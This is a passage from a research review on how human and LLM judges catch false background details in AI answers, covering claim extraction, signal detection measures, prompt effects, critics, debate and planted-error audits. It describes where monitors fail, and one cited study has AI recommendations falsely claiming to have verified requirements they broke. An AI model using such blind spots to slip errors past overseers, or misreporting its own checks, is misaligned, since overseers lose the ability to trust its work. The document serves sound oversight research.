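Some methods extract presuppositions directly, but mostly from questions. DEDUCE, the question-checking method from Wang and colleagues, prompts a model to extract both explicit and implicit claims and suggests considering what the user intends. In one of the prompt's examples, the model should extract "The Great Depression began before World War 1" from the question "When did the great depression begin before world war 1?" The prompt could be adapted for answers.

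Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, deal with presuppositions that the checking process itself introduces. To check the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928, a model might ask which Bollywood movie won, which takes for granted both that there were Oscars that year and that a Bollywood movie won one. Their method has a model rewrite the question as a series:

1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
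2. If so, did any Bollywood movie win it?
3. If so, which one?

The first answer is no, because the awards began in 1929.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro report that removing presuppositions consistently improves accuracy, but their figures show that most of the gain came from splitting the claim into questions. Across nine combinations of dataset and prompt, splitting raised balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points over a model that reasoned without the questions. Rewriting the questions to remove presuppositions then had effects ranging from a 1.8-point loss to a 1.0-point gain. Neither of their two collections of claims was designed around false presuppositions, so there may have been few for the rewriting to catch. They also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

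### Coverage

A checker can't reject a claim that the extractor never lists. Metropolitansky and Larson measured coverage by having a model break each sentence into pieces of information and judge whether the extracted claims included each verifiable piece. They ran four systems, all using GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The table also shows how many of each system's claims followed from the answer.

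| System | Verifiable details covered | Claims that follow from the answer | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 92% | 89% | 4.6 |
| Claimify | 88% | 99% | 3.3 |
| SAFE | 87% | 97% | 3.8 |
| VeriScore | 56% | 99% | 2.9 |

DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the text, so a grader using it would sometimes mark an answer down for something the answer didn't imply.

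These figures may overstate how often background details were restated as separate claims, because the researchers counted a verifiable detail as covered even if the claims included it only implicitly. For example, the claim "The late-afternoon earthquake broke the water mains" might count as covering the time of day, although a checker would still see it as background.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro got a similar figure, with questions that covered 87% to 89% of the parts of Wikipedia claims. Tweets were harder, and in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* the model's claims fully or partly matched only 190 (56%) of the 338 that people had written from a sample about US elections.

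### Detection and false alarms

The overall detection rate is the extractor's coverage multiplied by the share of false claims that the checker rejects. With 90% coverage and a checker that rejects 85% of false claims, it is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%. That is between the rates at which Baker and Wagner's students caught errors in "which" clauses (69%) and in main clauses (80%).

That advantage depends on how many of the background details the extractor finds. If it found fewer than 81% of them, the procedure would catch fewer background errors than the students did. An extractor that finds 90% of all the details in an answer could still miss half of the background ones. This would happen if a fifth of the details were background and it found all the others. The procedure would then catch about 43% of the background errors.

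The more claims a checker grades in an answer, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Suppose an answer contains 12 claims, all true, and the checker rejects 3% of true claims. If false alarms are independent, the chance that all 12 claims pass is 0.97 to the power of 12, or 69%, so 31% of such answers get at least one false alarm. If false alarms cluster in certain answers, fewer answers are affected, but each of those gets more false alarms.

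If 20 of 100 such answers contain one background error each and the other 80 are correct, the procedure catches about 15 of the 20 errors and raises a false alarm on about 24 of the correct answers. To keep false alarms to 5% of correct answers, the checker would have to wrongly reject no more than about 0.4% of true claims.

Current models appear far from that when they check presuppositions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* tested the checking step alone by giving models the correct presuppositions of each question as explicit statements. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash with web search.

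| Source of the questions | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SynQA2 (generated from a database of facts) | 94% | 76% |
| Cancer-Myth | 96% | 31% |

The model rejected false presuppositions more often than the 85% in the calculation above, but it also rejected 24% of the true ones in the easier set. At that rate, an answer with three true presuppositions would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers also labelled 100 real user questions and found false presuppositions in only about 13%. When they weighted their results to match that rate, answering the question without checking its premises scored better overall than any method that checked for false ones.

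Part of the problem may be that the checker had to choose between true and false. Niwa and colleagues also allow "not enough information", and people who could consult web pages gave that label to 29% of the claims in their collection. If a grader treated every such claim as an error, hardly any long answers would pass. The label should therefore lead to another search or lower confidence, not an automatic deduction.

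### Too little context, or too much

A claim can become false or change its meaning when an extractor takes it out of its answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE extracted the claim without the condition. People who examined 451 of SAFE's extracted facts judged 13% incomplete, and about half of those lacked a condition. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) argues that splitting text by a fixed procedure lets errors accumulate because it ignores how the parts depend on their context.

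Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether missing context affects the verdict on a claim. They added all the available context to each claim, searched for evidence again and compared the new verdict with the original. The two differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims, and the rates for the other three systems were similar.

Showing the checker the whole answer alongside a claim can clarify what the claim refers to, but it can also undo the benefit of separating them. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim and the passage that settled it, with or without the original question and answer. They told the models to judge only the claim and to use the question and answer only to work out what it referred to. With this context, the four smaller open models became much more inclined to accept claims. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported without the full answer and 93%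 with it. The two commercial models were less affected. GPT-5.1's F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5's only from 0.76 to 0.75.

The researchers suggest that the smaller models treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. Every model received the claim as a separate sentence, so the result doesn't show whether placement matters. But it is the best evidence here that a plausible answer can lead a judge to accept a false detail, even when the judge has the facts to reject it.

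Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a related effect when models answer questions. Most of the 16 fairly small models they tested answered a question more accurately when it was asked alone than when it was one of five in a longer request. Within the longer requests, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. A judge that has to check everything in an answer at once might lose accuracy in the same way.

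Some context can still help. Gong and colleagues found that older models checked the parts of a complex statement more accurately when they also saw the original statement. A reasonable compromise is to write the necessary context into the claim and withhold the rest of the answer. In the earthquake example, the claim about the mains would include "San Francisco" and "1906", which identify the earthquake, but not "late-afternoon", which is one of the things to check.

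Once an extractor has separated them, side details don't seem especially hard to check. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were more accurate on supplementary claims than on claims that answered the question directly. Sonnet 5, for example, was right on 77% of supplementary claims and 67% of direct ones. The supplementary claims were also worth checking, since about 22% of the claims that people could judge true or false were false in each group. But a supplementary claim isn't necessarily in the background of a sentence, so these results only suggest that the difficulty with background details is noticing them.

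### Where to stop

Every sentence takes countless things for granted. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, which an extractor could keep splitting until it reached "California exists". They conclude that there is no clear stopping point. Checking trivial claims costs money and produces false alarms. Doubling a list from 12 true claims to 24 would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 31% to 52%.

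One workable rule is to drop a presupposition if checking another claim would also settle it. No source would confirm that the earthquake broke San Francisco's water mains if the city had none, so the third claim in the earthquake table can be dropped. The claim about the time has to stay, because a source could confirm everything else in the answer without mentioning the time.

A fixed limit on the number of claims is riskier. *Decomposed Entailment* allows four claims per sentence, to a maximum of ten, so the earthquake answer would get four. If the extractor listed the most important claims first, it might leave out the time of day.

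Cost also limits how much anyone can check. The answers in Niwa and colleagues' study contained 11.3 claims on average, and having three people check a claim cost about $7.50, or roughly $85 per answer. Models are much cheaper, but a system that makes one call to extract 12 claims, and two per claim to write a search query and judge the evidence, still needs 25 calls for one answer. Liu and colleagues extracted 79 to 99 claims per answer from four leading models of the time, and collected around 1,700 to 2,200 web pages for each. A developer could reserve the full procedure for a sample of answers, or for subjects where a wrong detail could do harm.

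### Errors between claims

An answer can mislead even if each claim in it is true. For example, "Fires spread through San Francisco. The water mains broke" contains two true statements that together suggest the fires broke the mains. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced MontageLie, a test made of such cases. Its texts retell books and television episodes so that each claim is true but the overall story is false, which leaves a system that only checks claims one by one with no false claim to reject.

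Extractors also drop relations that an answer states openly. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE extracted about 25 facts per answer but missed an average of 1.24 statements of cause or timing. Their repair step reduced the number of missing facts by 37%. The earthquake table ends with a claim about why the fires lasted because a grader who checked only the time and the mains could pass an answer that gave the wrong explanation.

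### An extractor with the judge's blind spots

If the same model extracts the claims and judges them, it may miss the same details both times. Gong and colleagues split statements because they think language models tend to compare the overall meaning of a text with the evidence and miss small discrepancies. An extractor with that tendency could summarise the earthquake answer as a claim about broken mains and drop the time of day before any checking began.

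The extractor may also misjudge what a sentence presupposes. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), researchers reworded sentences so that a presupposition no longer followed. The models got only 24% to 52% of these cases right, apparently because they relied more on sentence structure than on meaning. An extractor that made this mistake would list background claims that the answer does not presuppose.

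Using several models helps, but models from different companies can still overlook many of the same facts. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 look for the incomplete and missing facts that people had identified. Individually, the models found 63%, 69% and 75% of them. Together, they found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 97% between them.

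A simple program can catch some omissions without relying on a model's judgement. Liu and colleagues' program marks any words in the answer that appear in none of the extracted claims. If the only claim were "The earthquake broke the water mains", it would mark "late-afternoon" as missing. But if the extractor had copied the whole sentence, the program would mark nothing, and the false time would still reach the judge as background.

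## Instructions, second readers and planted test errors

Claim extraction changes what the overseer reads, but a developer can also leave the answer as it is and warn the overseer about errors or add a second reader. The developer can also plant errors in test answers to find out what the overseer misses. Nearly all the evidence on these measures concerns errors in general, because the studies didn't compare the same falsehood when it was asserted and when it was presupposed.

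### Warnings and accuracy instructions

Baker and Wagner describe a test of warnings that used the passage calling Ronald Reagan a former governor of Montana. When Baker asked students to underline anything hard to understand, only 24% noticed the error. When she told them that some passages contained facts at odds with what they knew, 51% noticed it. Most said later that they knew Reagan had governed California. The passage stated the falsehood as background ("As governor of Montana, Ronald Reagan used to invite..."), but this is a single fact, and the test had no version that asserted it directly for comparison.

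Van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked people to decide whether questions like the Moses one were accurately phrased. In Büttner's table, people missed 33% of the wrong words when the instructions gave speed and accuracy equal weight, and 18% when the instructions stressed accuracy.

Neither summary gives a false alarm rate, which makes the gains hard to interpret. If false alarms in the Dutch experiment rose from 5% to 12%, for example, people just objected more often without getting better at telling sound questions from faulty ones.

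### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to tell errors from correct statements (sensitivity) from her readiness to object (bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An overseer who objects to true and false statements equally often has a d′ of 0. Researchers often measure bias with the criterion, c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which falls as an overseer becomes more willing to object. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, they adjust those rates slightly before using the formulas.

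Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, used this approach to find out what happens when a question puts the critical name in capitals, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?" They counted only questions about facts that participants turned out to know. Capitals raised detection from 53% to 66%, but also raised false alarms from 4% to 6%:

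- Without capitals: d′ = z(0.53) − z(0.04) = 0.08 + 1.75 = 1.83
- With capitals: d′ = z(0.66) − z(0.06) = 0.41 + 1.55 = 1.97

If sensitivity had stayed at 1.83 while false alarms rose to 6%, detection would have reached about 61%. So roughly eight of the 13 extra points came from a greater readiness to object, and five from better discrimination. Kamas and colleagues used different measures and also found changes in both readiness and discrimination.

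Two of their other experiments changed only bias. In one, participants first studied the correct facts, sometimes with "NOAH" in capitals. In the other, some participants only had to spot faulty questions, without answering the sound ones, which is closer to grading. This raised detection from 40% to 62%, but it also raised false alarms from 5% to 11%, and the difference in sensitivity was not significant.

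Kamas and colleagues apply the same criticism to Brédart and Modolo's French experiment. It had no matching true sentences, such as "It was Noah who took two animals...", so they argue that an "it was" phrase might make people readier to reject whatever follows it, true or false. Baker and Wagner don't report false alarms for each kind of clause, so their results are open to a similar doubt. Both experiments show that a falsehood's placement affects whether people report it, but not that placement affects how well people tell true from false.

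A change in bias can still be useful. The best small judges in *SLMJury* mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, so a prompt that made them more likely to object might improve their verdicts even if their sensitivity stayed the same. Whether it did would depend on how common wrong answers were and how much harm each false alarm did.

### Instructions for LLM judges

Telling a model to verify what it reads can help it detect more errors, though it may still miss most of them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two older open-weight models review the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Alharbi gives no false alarm rate, so some or all of the gain could come from a bias towards flagging more passages,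 whether or not they contain errors.

Some instructions mainly affect what a model reports. In the simulated court cases of *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, a reminder of the judge's duty raised how often Claude Opus 5 openly corrected the lawyer's error from 53% to 84%. It had no such effect on two other models. The reminder also didn't change how often the models adopted the error in their rulings.

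Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured detection and false alarms. They planted errors in AI-written explanations of moral judgements about pictures, then tried three prompts on an LLM judge. The d′ values in the table are calculated from their detection and false-alarm rates.

| What the prompt asked | False alarms | Omissions found | d′ for omissions | Invented details found | d′ for invented details |
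|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 0.35 | 82% | 1.76 |
| The same task, with three kinds of error defined | 20% | 79% | 1.65 | 99% | 3.17 |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | 80% | 0.84 |

Defining the kinds of error helped the judge a great deal without adding false alarms. With the extra instruction about missing premises, the judge caught more omissions but became worse overall at telling faulty explanations from sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations have an omission and the rest are sound. With the second prompt, the judge would catch 79 of the 100 and raise 180 false alarms. With the third, it would catch 11 more omissions but raise 270 more false alarms.

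For background errors, this suggests defining "a false detail mentioned in passing" as one of several kinds of error. A prompt that tells the judge to look for hidden assumptions could have the same drawbacks as the third prompt. Park and colleagues didn't test either approach on background errors.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that telling a judge of medical text to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised detection of wrong statements from 88% to 97%, but also raised false alarms from 53% to 73%. The judge's ability to rank faulty texts below sound ones hardly changed. With a different prompt, an instruction to report omissions raised detection of omissions from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. Developers therefore can't tell from an instruction's wording whether it will help a judge distinguish faulty texts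 from correct ones, so they need to test it on both.

Warning judges about their own materials has a similar trade-off. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested such a warning on judges checking whether answers cited internet standards that had since been replaced. The judges saw summaries of the old and new standards and, in some conditions, a record that wrongly listed the old one as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

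| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning restored nearly all the lost catches for three of the judges. It also brought back false alarms about older standards that were still valid. These rose from none to 6 of 48 for Gemini and from none to 8 of 48 for GPT-5.5, the same numbers as when the judges had no record. The judges seem to have stopped relying on the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

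Better evidence can matter much more than better instructions. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), six open-weight judges reviewed AI agents' work in simulated medical records, where each faulty run was paired with a correct one. For errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate was 0.80 to 0.83 when judges saw the whole run. It made little difference whether they gave an overall verdict, checked each step or followed a safety checklist. When they saw only the final answer, the figure was about zero, because both runs had the same final answer.

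The answer itself can also shift a judge's bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLM overseers check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had checked each requirement. When a recommendation was faulty, this account could falsely claim that the assistant had verified the requirement it had broken. The overseers still caught at least 99% of the errors. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most suspicious overseer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. The two Claude models hardly changed. The overseers were given the evidence against each faulty recommendation, so the study doesn't show what happens when an overseer has to recall a fact from memory.

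### Critics and debate

A second reader is useful if they notice what the first reader misses or direct the first reader's attention to it. Jain and colleagues found that evidence selected by an AI can help people a little, but the AI's verdict can mislead them.

A model acting as critic can also decide which items people check. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o answered questions from a medical image dataset and was right about 70% of the time. People had time to correct 30% of its answers. Answers picked at random included 85 errors, while those picked by a critic model included 149 to 170, depending on the critic. Overall accuracy after correction was 79% with random picks and 86% to 88% with a critic's picks. GPT-4o criticised its own answers about as well as the other models did.

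Critics miss errors too, and people have to check what they report. Anyone who looks only at what a critic flags will not see the errors it missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers, or 83%. In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, it found 60% overall, with 67% of those in formulas and 56% of those in the text.

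A human second reader does not make an AI judge safe either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, for a d′ of about 1.1.

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and an overseer decides which is right. This could help catch background errors, because the attacker has an incentive to dispute the late-afternoon time of the earthquake even though the user asked about the fires. But the attacker has to detect the error first, and an attacker rewarded for winning may also dispute correct details. The overseer still needs to know when the earthquake happened, or have a source for the time. The studies of critics above didn't test debate, so they don't show whether it would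 find more background errors than a critic working alone.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each catch 70% of errors, wrongly object to 10% of correct answers, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote catches 78% of errors and wrongly fails 3% of correct answers. If a single objection fails an answer, the judges catch 97% of errors but wrongly fail 27% of correct answers.

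If all three judges miss the same fifth of the errors, and each still catches 70% overall, a majority vote catches 77% and accepting any single objection catches only 80%. No voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses. If falsehoods stated as background are hard for all LLM judges, a panel of them will have the same weakness.

Real judges share many mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a cheap judge that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident mistakes across seven sets of ratings, covering essays, dialogue and assistants' answers, the LLM judges gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time. Independent mistakes would have matched about 50.3% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies gave the same wrong rating 94.8% of the time. The median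 of the judges' ratings was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

In most of these mistakes, the judges disagreed with human ratings of quality rather than overlooking a falsehood. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that some may reflect rating conventions that the human raters knew and the judges didn't. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting much from a vote, but it doesn't show which factual errors judges share.

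Different systems can still find different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so a reader might have to sort through many mistaken complaints to find the 93.

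Litvak pooled every complaint, whereas a vote discards any that only one judging system raises. Because a falsehood stated as background may well be noticed by only one judge, a developer could send each lone complaint to a fact-checker instead of letting the other judges outvote it.

### An audit of placement

A developer who wants to know whether her own overseers miss more background errors can test it directly. For each fact, she writes a false sentence in three placements and a true control in each:

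| Placement | False version | True control |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The earthquake struck in the late afternoon. It broke the water mains. | The earthquake struck in the early morning. It broke the water mains. |
| "Which" clause | The earthquake, which struck in the late afternoon, broke the water mains. | The earthquake, which struck in the early morning, broke the water mains. |
| Presupposed | The earthquake that struck in the late afternoon broke the water mains. | The earthquake that struck in the early morning broke the water mains. |

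She puts the sentences into otherwise correct answers of the kind her overseers normally grade. Each overseer sees only one of the six versions of a given fact, because someone who has read two would notice what changed. But each overseer sees every placement across different facts. The overseers mark which words are wrong, so that a complaint about something else doesn't count as a catch. Afterwards, she asks them directly about each fact to check whether they knew it.

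The true controls matter because a difference in detection could come entirely from bias. Suppose overseers catch 80% of asserted falsehoods and 69% of background ones, as in Baker and Wagner's paragraphs, but also object to 10% of true assertions and 5% of true background details. Then d′ is 2.12 for assertions and 2.14 for background. The overseers would be just as good at judging background details, but less willing to object to them. If asked to object more readily, they would catch more of those errors but also raise more false alarms.

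The audit needs a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 69%, with a two-sided 5% significance test and independent judgements, the number needed for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.11² ≈ 240

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Six versions require about 1,450 judgements, or 60 each from about 24 overseers. Judgements by the same person, or about the same fact, aren't independent. Rotating the versions evenly keeps skilled overseers and easy facts from favouring one placement, but the analysis still has to allow for differences between overseers and between facts.

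Asking an LLM judge the same question 240 times doesn't give 240 independent judgements, so the developer needs many different facts. But a judge that keeps no memory between requests can grade every version of each fact without being influenced by the other versions. This allows a paired comparison, which can need fewer facts. If the judge caught 15% of the falsehoods only when they were asserted and 4% only when they were presupposed, about 120 facts would be enough.

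Existing software could run much of this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to alter answers and lets people accept, edit or reject the changes before a judge grades them. One of its tests changes an answer so that the correct verdict is reversed, while others change only the layout, wording or length. None presents the same falsehood as an assertion in one version and a presupposition in another, but a developer could add that test.

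She would need far more items than Dev and colleagues, who used ten per test on three of their four benchmarks. With ten judgements per version, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 69% would be about 19 points, which is larger than the difference. Dev and colleagues also found that changes in spacing and layout could alter judges' scores, so the audit should keep the layout the same in all six versions.

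People who plant test errors also have to check that each falsehood is the only mention of the fact, because a second, correct mention would let the overseer catch the error by noticing the contradiction. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their medical notes appeared in more than one place.

### Rare errors

An audit in which half the answers contain errors will probably make overseers look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Visual-search researchers say this happens because searchers learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so they need stronger evidence before they report anything, and because they stop looking sooner.

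An overseer who becomes more reluctant to object can miss many more errors, even if her sensitivity stays the same. With a d′ of 2.12, she catches 80% of errors if she objects to 10% of correct answers. If a long run of correct answers makes her so reluctant that she objects to only 2% of correct answers, she catches 53% of errors. If she also stops reading closely once the main explanation seems right, her sensitivity to errors in side details will probably fall too.

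Most of the paragraphs Baker and Wagner's students read contained errors, so the students may have caught a larger share of errors in both kinds of clause than graders would when errors are rare. It is unclear whether the gap in detection between the two kinds of clause would be larger or smaller with rare errors.

One solution is to plant the errors in the overseers' ordinary work. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If one answer in 20 contained a planted falsehood, collecting 240 judgements on each of the three false versions would take about 14,400 answers, so the audit would have to run alongside normal grading for some time. The developer must also keep the planted answers out of the training data.

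Planting errors changes the behaviour it measures. It makes errors more common, and telling overseers afterwards which ones they missed reminds them that errors occur. Both should counter the reluctance to object that comes from seeing mostly correct answers. But overseers who object more readily will also raise more false alarms, and they may learn to look for the kind of error the developer plants and overlook others. Planting errors in all three placements, with varied wording, makes overlooking other kinds less likely.

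An LLM judge that grades each answer in a separate request can't learn from earlier answers that errors are rare, but its prompt can state how common they are. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion shifted by 1.19 on average, and whenever it moved, it moved towards answering "AI". Sensitivity changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Telling an LLM judge that many answers contain background errors would therefore probably make it object more often, without making it much better at finding them.
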